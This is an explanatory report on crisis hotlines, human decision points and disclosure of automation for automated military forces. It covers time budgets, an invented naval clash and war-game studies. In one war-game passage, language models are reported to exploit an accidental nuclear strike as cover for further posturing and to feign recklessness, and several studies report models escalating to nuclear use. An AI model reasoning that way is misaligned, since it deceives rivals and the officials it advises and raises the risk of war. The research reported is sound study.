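# Crisis Communication for Automated Military Systems: Hotlines, Required Human Decisions and Disclosure of Automation

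## What crisis communication has to do when forces are automated

Crisis communication is the exchange of messages between rival governments, or between their armed forces, during an incident that could start or widen a war. Its best-known instrument is the hotline, a standing, authenticated line between two sides. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in June 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline helps only if officials have time to find out what happened, decide what to say and reach their counterparts before the forces in the field take much further action.

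Automation shrinks that room because a machine that detects, classifies and fires within seconds can act several times before a duty officer has picked up a telephone. When both rivals field such machines, each may be reacting to the other. Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" and Americans of "hyperwar", according to *AI and International Stability* (2021), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Both terms are forecasts of combat too fast for humans to control. So far, militaries have automated particular jobs, and the danger differs a good deal between them.

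### What militaries have automated

Militaries use automation most routinely for sensing and decision support. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which US commanders used in the air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture, identified targets, and proposed which unit should strike each one and with what. US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Officers supposedly reviewed every target. Klare reports a concern that review at that pace becomes a formality because of automation bias, in which people come to trust a machine's recommendations and stop checking them.

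Software of this kind can bring two states close to a clash without firing anything. According to four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN, US forces prepared earlier in 2026 to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report listed its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation when they found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) quotes one of the sources as saying that the report "almost started a war". A human check worked here, but ships are slow, and the officials had time to look again.

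Air and missile defence leaves far less time. The Phalanx gun on US warships detects fast incoming objects by radar and shoots at them without human permission (*Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, Defense One, 2025). Kunstmann (2025) explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the gun is a ship's last protection against a threat seconds from impact, and people react too slowly. Bode (2021) catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated. Lt. Gen. Sean Gainey, then head of the Pentagon's joint missile defence command, said at the symposium covered by Defense One that future systems should identify a threat and select the interceptor themselves.

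An uncrewed patrol boat has nobody aboard to hear a shouted warning and judge how to respond. The US Navy first sent an uncrewed surface vessel out with a carrier strike group in October 2026, according to Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026). Seck (2026) reports in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* that the service wants such boats to do more. CNAS notes that drones have already figured in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

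Cyber defence is also becoming automated. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes Project Griffin, a US plan for AI agents that read feeds from the Army's network sensors and automatically carry out defensive actions. An Army official expressed concern that an enemy could attack the agents themselves.

A state's automated posture is the set of military functions it has handed to machines and the conditions under which those machines act alone. The degree of automation can vary within the same force. For example, a navy may let a gun fire unsupervised but require human approval to launch a missile.

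### In, on and out of the loop

Descriptions of a person's role usually refer to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The US military's definitions come from its Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. This includes guided missiles that home in by themselves after launch. With a human on the loop, the weapon picks its own targets while an operator watches and can halt it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention.

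These definitions have no international standing. The directive exempts cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover Maven, Project Griffin or an unarmed patrol boat. Its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" does not mean that a person controls each shot, because someone may exercise that judgement hours earlier, when deciding where to deploy the weapon and under what rules. A rival who reads the policy still cannot tell whether anyone will be watching when the weapon fires.

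DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the idea of a human "in the loop" suits simple, linear systems but is no longer useful for complex ones. With Maven, for example, an officer who approves a strike with a click is formally in the loop, even though software found the target and chose the munition. For crisis communication, the last moment at which a person can stop the machine and how long that person has to think matter more than whether someone is formally in the loop.

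### Three ways a conflict grows

In *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, researchers at the RAND Corporation sorted escalation by how it comes about.

A state escalates deliberately when it takes a step knowing that it will, or could, intensify the conflict. Germany, for example, began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War hoping to strangle the British war economy.

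Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts deliberately without realising that it is crossing a line that matters to the other side. In late 1950 UN forces drove north through Korea, and China entered the war. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the line was the 38th parallel. Historians had long believed that UN forces provoked Beijing much further north, by approaching the Yalu River on the Chinese border. Since scholars needed decades to locate the line, commanders at the time had little chance of recognising it.

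Accidental escalation results from a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

A state has to deter deliberate escalation. It reduces inadvertent escalation by making its own red lines clear and learning its rival's, and it reduces accidental escalation through training, reliable equipment and firm rules of engagement. The London case also shows that one kind can lead to another, since a navigational error led to deliberate decisions by both governments.

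Incidents involving automated forces are hard to classify. As CNAS points out, a machine can follow its programming exactly and still do something no commander would have wanted. The escalation is inadvertent if the machine's operators foresaw the act when they set the rules but not what it would mean to the rival, and accidental if nobody foresaw the act. In both cases, the state that comes under fire has to guess whether it was a signal from the other side's leaders or a fault. In *AI and International Security*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas likewise describes how weak software can cause malfunctions, which can then lead to miscalculation between states.

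### What a message can and cannot do

A state can use a message to tell its rival that nobody ordered an attack, which the rival may not be able to learn from the attack itself. The German government had about a day to say so in August 1940, but it is doubtful that the British government would have believed it in the middle of an air war. Such a message is more likely to be believed between states still at peace.

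A side whose machine has acted unexpectedly can also use a message to ask for time. It may not know at first why this happened, and saying early that it is investigating gives the other side a reason to delay its response. CNAS also sees a use for a direct military channel before anything goes wrong. One side can ask how an uncrewed vehicle in a contested area will behave, and the other can explain. Because the exchange is private, neither side has to posture for its domestic audience.

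Finally, the two sides can agree to stop, but the agreement works only as far as each side can reach its own forces. Militaries give vehicles autonomy partly so that they can carry on when radio links fail, and nobody can recall a vehicle that has lost its link. Human forces have had the same problem. American and British troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not reached them.

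A message can be received and still be misunderstood. In 1950 Beijing tried to convey that it would enter the Korean War, but it did so too subtly and did not realise that Washington had misunderstood. The sender may also be lying, because a state that has attacked on purpose has every reason to call the attack an accident and ask the other side to wait an hour before responding. The receiving side therefore needs evidence besides the message, and the most useful evidence is what the sender's forces do next.

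A hotline cannot settle the dispute that brought the forces face to face or stop a government that has decided to attack. CNAS (2024), in a later commentary on incidents in the Middle East and the South China Sea, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. If so, better communication would prevent fewer wars than its advocates suppose. This is a serious objection, but leaders often authorise force in response to an event, and a message can still change their decision if it rests on a false belief about what the other side intended. The historical record also comes mostly from forces in which people decided when to fire, so it is a weak guide to how often automated systems will cause incidents that nobody chose.

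### Confidence-building measures and arms control

A hotline is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes intentions clearer or contact easier without limiting forces. The term entered diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed to notify one another of major military activities and exchange information about them. Puscas writes in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that such measures need not address the root causes of a conflict, which is a large part of their appeal to governments that agree on little else.

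Arms control goes further than confidence-building, because states agree not to develop, field or use certain weapons. A treaty against guns that fire unsupervised would be arms control, while telling a rival which of one's ships carry such guns is a confidence-building measure. The two categories overlap. The typology of confidence-building measures that CNAS borrows from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins includes communication, inspection and "rules of the road" for military operations, but also limits on readiness, which constrain forces.

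Governments disagree about the role of the softer measures. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement have insisted that they must not replace binding rules, while Türkiye wants them to come first. The record does not clearly support either side. China and India had several such agreements covering their disputed border and still fought there in 2020, but both generally kept to their understanding not to use firearms, which probably reduced the number of deaths. A state that visibly works to avoid escalation may also signal that it fears a fight, and *Dangerous Thresholds* includes the warning that a rival could take this as a reason to push harder.

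### The three remedies and how they depend on one another

The oldest remedy is the hotline, but people at both ends need minutes to read, translate and decide, and automated forces may act before then. Hotlines therefore now need a machine-speed provision, a rule or technical feature that lets part of the exchange happen automatically, before a person has read or written anything. An example would be an alert sent automatically when a patrol boat fires its weapon.

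Another approach is to slow the forces down with pause thresholds, which are conditions, fixed in advance, at which an automated system must stop and wait for a person. A named person must then make a decision, called the human decision point, before action continues. US policy already contains a unilateral version. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator. Such a rule cannot make a Phalanx gun wait when a missile is seconds away, but it might govern what the ship does after the missile is down.

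The remaining remedy is posture transparency, which means telling a rival or the public which forces are automated and how they will behave. Without handing over any code, a navy might disclose that its uncrewed boats will fire only if fired upon, or mark the ones that steer themselves. But every disclosed rule gives an enemy some information about how to get around it, and militaries will weigh that risk before each disclosure.

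None of these measures does much alone. A hotline, for example, is of little use unless the forces wait while leaders talk. Suppose two governments reach each other ten minutes after a clash and agree to stop, but their automated systems have kept firing at each other for nine of those minutes. The leaders are then discussing a situation that has already changed, and each has new losses to answer for.

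Waiting can also be dangerous if the rival does not know about it. To the rival, a drone that has halted at a pause threshold looks much like one that has broken down or is holding position for an attack, so the rival may seize it or shoot at it. A rival that knows about the pause may try to exploit it, which is a reason for both sides to adopt such rules.

Disclosure needs a channel because a software update can change a force's posture overnight. Declarations therefore go out of date quickly, and questions about them will come at the worst moments. Disclosure also makes messages sent over the channel easier to believe. A government's claim that its boat fired by itself is much easier to believe if it said a year earlier that its boats could do this than if it had never mentioned it.

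Whoever designs such an arrangement has to start with how many minutes or seconds people really have and how they use that time under pressure. The next steps are to set up the hotline and its staff, then to list the incidents worth reporting and word the reports. The two sides need to settle all of this before they can decide what their machines may exchange unattended and where the machines must stop for a person. The politics come last, and their closest test is the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026, reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

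## How much time people have, and what war games show

A time budget lists every step from a sensor's detection to the arrival of an answer from the other capital, and how long each one takes. A hotline speeds up some of these steps and a pause threshold delays others, so a designer who skips the budget may spend years improving a step that wasn't the problem.

### Drawing up the budget

The first entries cover what the machines do. A sensor picks up an object, software classifies it, a weapon fires or holds fire, and the vehicle sends a report to nearby units over a data link. The next entries cover the people on the same side. An officer on watch notices the alarm, works out what it means and reports it. A headquarters compares the report with other sources, and the ministry decides whether to contact the rival and how much to admit. The remaining entries cover the exchange with the rival.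 Staff draft, translate and send a message, and the people who receive it have to find someone senior, ask their own forces whether it is true, and reply.

For each step, the time budget should give a range of durations, who or what performs the step, and whether anyone could stop the process at that point. A drill on a weekday morning gives the short end of the range. For the long end, planners should assume that it is night, the communications link is bad, and the officer has never seen that alarm before.

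The planner then puts all the steps on one timeline that starts at the first shot. Adding the durations end to end would hide the fact that the machines keep acting while people are still reading. On the timeline, the planner can mark when the machines take the last step that makes the crisis much worse and when a person first understands what is going on. If the machines' step comes first, people can affect it only through rules they wrote beforehand. The planner also needs a time budget for the rival, because its officers see different alarms and the two governments cannot settle anything until the slower one has caught up.

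*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) separates time that is inherently short, such as a missile's flight, from shortages that commanders create by pressing people to keep up with a machine. Its example of a created shortage comes from press investigations of Israeli targeting in Gaza. Anonymous sources told reporters that AI systems had raised the output of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and one source described spending about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. If that account is right, the 20 seconds came from the army's own expectations rather than an incoming weapon, and a government can lengthen that sort of limit by giving an order.

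### The shortest clocks

A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, according to Amoroso and colleagues. In that time, satellites or radars have to detect the launch, staff have to judge whether it is real, someone has to reach the head of government, and any order has to get to the forces. Leaders therefore have only part of the half hour to deliberate.

A conventional attack may leave just as little time. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, an essay by an American infantry officer and two academics, describes a hypothetical AI system that warns of Russian tanks crossing the Suwałki Gap, the stretch of Polish–Lithuanian border between Belarus and Kaliningrad. The system proposes several defensive options, and the commander has minutes to pick one. Checking the report or consulting the contingency plans would take too long,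 so the commander would probably trust the system.

Close-in air defence works in seconds. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second, so if a ship's radar first detects it 6 kilometres away, the crew has about 20 seconds. At three times the speed of sound, the crew has about six. The time budget should allow no time for human judgement at this stage, and should place the human decision earlier, when someone switches a gun like the Phalanx to automatic.

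Automated cyber responses have no flight time, and *Preventing a flash war* puts the reaction time of military AI at fractions of a second. Explaining a response to a foreign government may be slow, because an analyst must first work out what the software did and why.

Orders also take time to reach the machines. In its account of a two-day war game about Taiwan, the Atlantic Council notes that autonomous underwater vehicles, unlike aerial drones, communicate too poorly to be given new tasks immediately. A ministry might decide within ten minutes to call off a submerged vehicle but have to wait until it next makes contact to deliver the order.

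### An invented encounter at sea

This example is invented, including the times. A northern and a southern navy patrol a disputed stretch of sea with uncrewed boats, and both navies' rules let the boats return fire. One night, a northern boat fires after its software misclassifies a southern boat's sharp turn as an attack run.

| Time after first shot | What happens | Could a person change it? |
|---|---|---|
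| 0 seconds | The northern boat fires | No, nobody has seen anything yet |
| 2 seconds | The southern boat automatically returns fire | No |
| 30 seconds | Nearby boats on both sides join in | Only through a rule set beforehand |
| 5 minutes | A northern watch officer understands that the boats are fighting | Yes, if the links to the boats still work |
| 30 minutes | The northern ministry understands | Yes, it can restrain its other forces and prepare a message |
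| 90 minutes | The southern capital understands the northern account | Yes, the two governments can agree to stop |

The nearby boats turn one machine's mistake into a battle four and a half minutes before any person understands that there is a fight. At one shot every two seconds, the first pair of boats alone could fire 150 times in the five minutes before the officer understands, though they would probably run out of ammunition or sink sooner. The shooting could therefore be over before the officer knows it began, without anyone having decided to start or stop it.

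A better hotline could shorten only the last hour, between the time the northern ministry understands what happened and the time the southern capital does. With a perfect line, both capitals would know at 30 minutes. That would be a large gain, because by then people are deciding about crewed warships, air strikes and public accusations, and they can still hold those back. But the neighbouring boats would already have joined, since they needed only 30 seconds.

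An alert sent automatically to both navies' watch floors might let the officer understand what is happening after two minutes instead of five, which is still too late for the 30-second mark. A rule that neighbouring boats must wait for a human decision takes effect in time because the navy installs it in advance. However, the boat under fire then fights alone for several minutes and may be lost. A navy might accept this risk for an uncrewed boat but is unlikely to accept it for a frigate with a crew of two hundred.

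The 90 minutes available also have to be compared with the flight time of the fastest weapon that might be used. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so one launched at the first shot would land before the northern ministry had understood the clash at sea.

The example is based on the assumption that automation makes the incident grow, and official bodies have assumed much the same. The US National Security Commission on AI expected AI to speed up war and leave less time and space for de-escalation, in a passage quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'Artificial Escalation'*. Since no two states have yet faced each other in a crisis of this kind, researchers have turned to war games, in which players act as governments or commanders in an invented conflict.

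### People playing with automated forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, drew on a war game in which the opposing forces included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed the autonomy settings of their forces to signal resolve, much as governments have put crewed forces on alert. This complicates any time budget, because a government may give its machines more freedom during a crisis, just when its officials most need time. Wong and colleagues also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

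They called the study exploratory and recommended playing more scenarios. One game can show that machine speed can cause escalation nobody wanted, but not how often this would happen or how much the result depended on those players and that scenario.

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, objected that warnings about AI and escalation were untested and rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative games. In early 2023 they ran a randomised experiment, described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players, each with at least ten years in national security, acted for a nuclear-armed state whose treaty ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers scripted the rival to escalate in every round, first with a limited strike on the ally and then with conventional attacks on the players' own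 satellites, early-warning radars and airfields. One group received an estimate of how far the rival had built AI into its military and government, while the other knew only that the rival had AI.

Knowing about the rival's AI had no statistically significant effect on how players handled the opening crisis, which parts of the rival's military network they attacked, or how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. Over 60% of players in each group combined several instruments, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, and nobody relied on force alone. But in the last round, players who knew about the AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave a way out of the conflict, while those who did not know struck harder with conventional weapons, reasoning that they had to make up for their lack of information.

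CSIS concluded that AI is not inherently escalatory. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI and only one group knew about it. With 29 people split into two groups, the experiment could also detect only a large effect. More important for the time budget, the players chose from menus after discussion, and no machine acted while they talked. The game tested how experienced officials reason once they have gathered, which corresponds to the later rows of the naval example.

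*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a war game about an accident with an AI weapon. In the game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised the US president while a carrier group faced a swarm of Chinese maritime militia boats near Taiwan. Teams first recommended rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then used it whatever they had advised, it malfunctioned, and Chinese militiamen died. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither significantly affected the experts' choices. Their choices did depend on whether China then sought to escalate or to preserve the status quo. The experts were therefore responding mainly to China's behaviour after the accident, which crisis communication tries to influence. But the organisers had told them that the weapon had malfunctioned, and nobody played the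 Chinese side, so the game did not test whether China would believe that explanation.

### Language models as players

The same researchers also had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, play the game by simulating teams of experts. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. The models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. The simulated players agreed with each other too easily, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so the models were a poor guide to how a real group of officials would argue. These models are now outdated, but the study remains unusual in having human experts play the same game.

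Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, ran war games without human players. Eight copies of one model each governed a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran the simulation with five models and three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and scored each action for escalation. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and tended towards arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which lacks the training on human feedback that makes commercial models less harmful, performed worst. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports similar results from a 2025 test of 12 later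 models.

The scores were fairly easy to lower. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral scenario with a small model from the French company Mistral, ten times for each setting. The average score was 6.37. It fell by 57% when they prompted the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting, and by 48% when they lowered the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. The de-escalation prompt also ended nuclear use. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work were premature. But their evidence comes from one small model, which still escalated over the 14 days even with these changes.

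*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games, totalling 329 turns, in which three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the rival's move, announced what it intended to do, and then secretly chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight available forms of concession or surrender.

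Deadlines changed behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games with no time limit and in every game that had one. The deadline was a final turn, after which a loss was permanent, and the models had as long as they needed to think about each move. The games therefore resemble the situation of a leader facing certain defeat more than that of an officer with 20 seconds to decide. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, and acknowledges that their effect cannot be fully separated from the other details.

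The accidents in Payne's war games bear more directly on hotlines. In 86% of the games, the program at least once replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one and told only that model. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered a "strictly limited" set of tactical strikes and the program turned them into all-out nuclear war. A government in that position would urgently want to say that it had made a mistake. The models sometimes exploited the accident instead. Claude reasoned that its unintended step, which the rival took to be deliberate, could provide cover for further nuclear posturing. Gemini planned to profit from looking more reckless than it was.

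Credibility did not reliably prevent escalation either. Two copies of Claude that found each other highly credible used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible, and neither went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Credible messages made each side surer of what the other would do, so their effect depended on whether they promised restraint or threatened attack.

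### Why one model can look both cautious and reckless

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran a much larger test and found much less violence. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios, about half of them crises that might escalate, and collected roughly 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, making up 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. An earlier paper, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), found even more restraint. In its English-language geopolitical scenarios, models chose to escalate once in over 700 decisions.

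At the other extreme, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on the last move of a board game against an opponent who could not retaliate. The prompt told them that their leaders expected a win and that a nuclear launch guaranteed one, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. Five models launched in most runs whatever the circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when it was already winning. That rate rose to 93% when the prompt included an instruction to reason in English, but was 37% when the instruction named Japanese instead.

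GPT-5.2 took part in three of these tests. It used nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' test, in 17% or 100% of its games in Payne's, depending on the deadline, and in 93% to 100% of its runs in Touchent's. The measures differ, and a game of many turns offers more chances to cross a threshold than a single answer does. Even so, differences between the tests must largely explain such a wide spread, so no single percentage can describe how AI behaves in a crisis.

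Instructions about winning are a likely cause of escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run a border crisis between two nuclear states, writing their own moves instead of picking from a list. The players avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson also told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis led to nuclear use. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot separate the effect of the goal from that of the free-form moves. They propose a few hundred runs of one scenario, varying the goal and the move format separately. This would take few resources and ought to be done before anyone designs policy around Payne's 95%.

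Comparison with human players offers little reassurance. Proud Prophet, a 1983 US war game with human players, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). Most of the model studies also lack human players for comparison, a limitation that Jensen and colleagues acknowledge in their own benchmark. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that war games produce fundamentally human data, shaped by careers, institutions and professional habits. On that view, games between models mostly provide evidence about the models.

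Critics also point out that no military would put a chatbot in charge of a nuclear arsenal. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch decision, now or later. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of that decision. The simulations are therefore not credible as forecasts of machines starting nuclear wars by themselves. They are still relevant to the use of models as advisers, because staff under pressure may well ask one for options. In the naval example, that would happen between the fifth and ninetieth minutes.

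When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each crisis question five times, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions. On 24%, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A ministry that consults such a model once, at minute 30, cannot know whether asking again would have produced different advice. The results apply only to the versions tested, which developers replace every few months, so a ministry would have to repeat the test on the model it uses.

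This research offers little evidence about the first 30 seconds. Language models do not steer the patrol boats in the example or aim a Phalanx gun, and the games did not time the models' reasoning. Of the games described here, only RAND's reported an effect of machine speed itself. The argument for planning around speed therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic of the time budget. Two boats can escalate quickly without being aggressive, just by obeying a sensible rule about returning fire. *Preventing a flash war* makes the same point about interacting systems in general, citing the 2010 stock market crash as a precedent, and adds that a person in the loop on one side may only delay the escalation unless there is a way to halt it on all sides.

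### Whether faster information calms a crisis

Automation also affects what people know, and this can make crises less dangerous. Crises are dangerous partly because each side has to guess what the other has and intends. CSIS argues that warnings about new technology tend to overlook this, and that algorithms that reduce uncertainty should support deterrence. Its war game offers some evidence. Players who knew about the rival's AI chose the mildest signals, mostly diplomatic and intelligence moves, ten times, compared with four times in the other group. They expected the rival's systems to notice a small gesture, so they saw less need for a large one. The numbers are small, but the reasoning is plausible, and a side that can signal quietly has more steps left before it uses force.

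*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from RUSI, a London defence institute, describes a use for AI before any crisis begins. Planners could explore thousands of possible conflicts and learn where escalation tends to get out of control and where governments can contain it. Because the simulations' results depend so much on how the prompts are worded, planners would need to vary the prompts as widely as the scenarios.

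Amoroso and colleagues doubt that faster processing by AI in nuclear early warning will leave leaders more of the half hour, as its supporters hope. Staff have to take time to examine every alarm, because even a system that is almost always right can report an attack that is not happening, and believing it would be disastrous. They also have to do this without a clear view of how the software reached its answer. If the software saves three minutes and the checking takes four, the leader has one minute less to decide. AI saves time only where people can confirm a report faster than they could have produced it themselves, for instance by looking at a photograph that the software has picked out.

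How quickly a government wants to be able to respond also depends on whether it expects its forces to survive a first strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear states confident of being able to retaliate after an attack are less likely to adopt AI in ways that raise the risk of escalation at machine speed. Such a state can wait to see whether a warning was true. A government that expects to lose its forces in the first strike cannot wait, however good its information, and will be tempted to let machines respond sooner.

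In the naval encounter, better information would help most after the fifth minute, too late to stop the neighbouring boats from joining at 30 seconds. Within a few minutes, software that pieced together the boats' logs could show the northern ministry that its own boat had fired first, and what mistaken reading led it to fire. The ministry could then send the southern capital an explanation with evidence well before the ninetieth minute.

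## Setting up a line that will be answered

In the naval example, an hour passes between the northern ministry understanding the clash and the southern capital understanding the northern account. Governments have taken far longer in real crises. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a conciliatory letter. It took about twelve hours to reach Washington because embassy staff had to translate it, encode it and cable it in sections. Two days later, Radio Moscow broadcast Khrushchev's acceptance of a settlement, partly because the diplomatic channels were slow.

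The hotline of June 1963 removed most of that delay. Its designers had to decide whom to connect, how the two sides would write to each other, how each would know that a message was genuine, and what would happen if the cable broke. Designers today face the same decisions and must also plan for a rival that receives the call and does not answer.

### Whom to connect

The 1963 line linked the US and Soviet leaderships. Its best-known use came during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the US aircraft heading towards the area were going to the ship's aid. The message gave Soviet commanders the reason for movements they could already see. A government whose uncrewed boats have just behaved unexpectedly will need to send a similar message.

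However, a leaders' line is poorly suited to the early minutes of such an incident. In the naval example, the watch officer knows about the fight 25 minutes before the ministry does. If only the leaders have a line, the officer's information has to go up one chain of command and down the other before it reaches the person who can call off the southern boats.

India and Pakistan have a line at a lower level, between the two officers who direct military operations. On 10 May 2025, the fourth day of fighting, the Pakistani officer telephoned the Indian one in mid-afternoon, and they agreed that firing would stop at 5 p.m. Indian time. Both men could pass orders directly to their forces, so one conversation was enough. The same line had been available during the previous three days, while the fighting grew. Outsiders were also involved. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*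 (2026) lists spring 2025 among the occasions when the United States helped the two countries reduce risk, though India denies that anyone else brokered the ceasefire. The line helped the two countries carry out the decision to stop quickly, but there is little sign that it led them to make that decision.

The United States and Russia had another such line in Syria, where their aircraft shared the same airspace. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) reports that engineers and policy experts at a 2024 workshop cited it as an example of a direct link between commanders, with procedures suited to those two militaries.

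A technical centre, an office whose whole job is to send and receive official messages, can operate at a level between commanders and leaders. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open one in each capital, called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. At the signing, Reagan (1987) described them as the first new direct channel between Washington and Moscow since the hotline. The American centre is in the State Department and its messages go to the Russian defence ministry, so diplomats at one end deal with officers at the other. This seems to work because the staff mostly transmit messages written by others and do not negotiate.

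Automated forces probably need lines at all three levels. The watch floors would exchange the first facts, the ministries or centres would exchange explanations, and the leaders would have their own line for decisions only they can make. The agreement should name offices instead of individuals, since officers change posts every few years. It should also give the officers at both ends the same authority, because a northern officer who can order boats to hold fire gains little from reaching a southern officer who can only record the message.

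Adding countries makes the line useful in more crises but harder to agree on. According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington has proposed a crisis communication arrangement among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), but in May 2026 the State Department said its proposals had not yet gained consensus. A more ambitious design, CATALINK, would link the leaders of all nine nuclear-armed states. *Last Chance* (2020), from the Nautilus Institute, Stanley Center and Technology for Global Security, sets out how it would work, and the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, is still developing it. CATALINK would supplement existing hotlines, which is sensible because two governments that trust their own line have no reason to give it up for an untried one.

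### Text, voice and language

The 1963 hotline was a pair of teletype links, which send typed messages, and not the red telephone shown in films. A leader can reread a typed message, show it to advisers and keep it as a record. A live call between leaders who share no language depends on interpreters and leaves little time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated. Later agreements added satellite links in the 1970s and fax in the 1980s, which let the two governments send maps and diagrams as well. A ministry explaining a software fault would need a similar way to send images, because a boat's radar track may be more persuasive than a written description of it.

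*Last Chance* estimates that it takes roughly 10 minutes to start a CATALINK device, type a message, send it, and decrypt and read it at the other end. This best-case estimate assumes that an operator is already waiting at the far end, the message travels by slow radio, and a person does an initial translation. A question and its answer would therefore take about 20 minutes, plus the time needed to find out the facts and decide what to say. In the naval example, this fits into the hour between minute 30 and minute 90. If a long-range missile with a flight time of 30 minutes is already in the air, the two sides can complete one exchange with 10 minutes left.

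Prearranged messages are the easiest way to save time. Each pair of CATALINK users would store a set of messages in advance, already translated and with an agreed military meaning, so the sender would need to transmit only a code. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers work on a similar principle. Their founding protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, requires the two sides to agree on the scope and format of what they send. For the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, they drew up more than three dozen message formats, according to the Federation's *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. A set format lets an operator find the launch date or missile type without reading the other language.

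A form does not help with an event that its drafters did not foresee, and incidents with automated systems will often be unforeseen. The 1987 protocol also lets either side send other messages at its own discretion, "as a display of good will". A new line should have the same clause, because without it an official with an urgent and unusual message may waste time asking whether the channel can be used for it.

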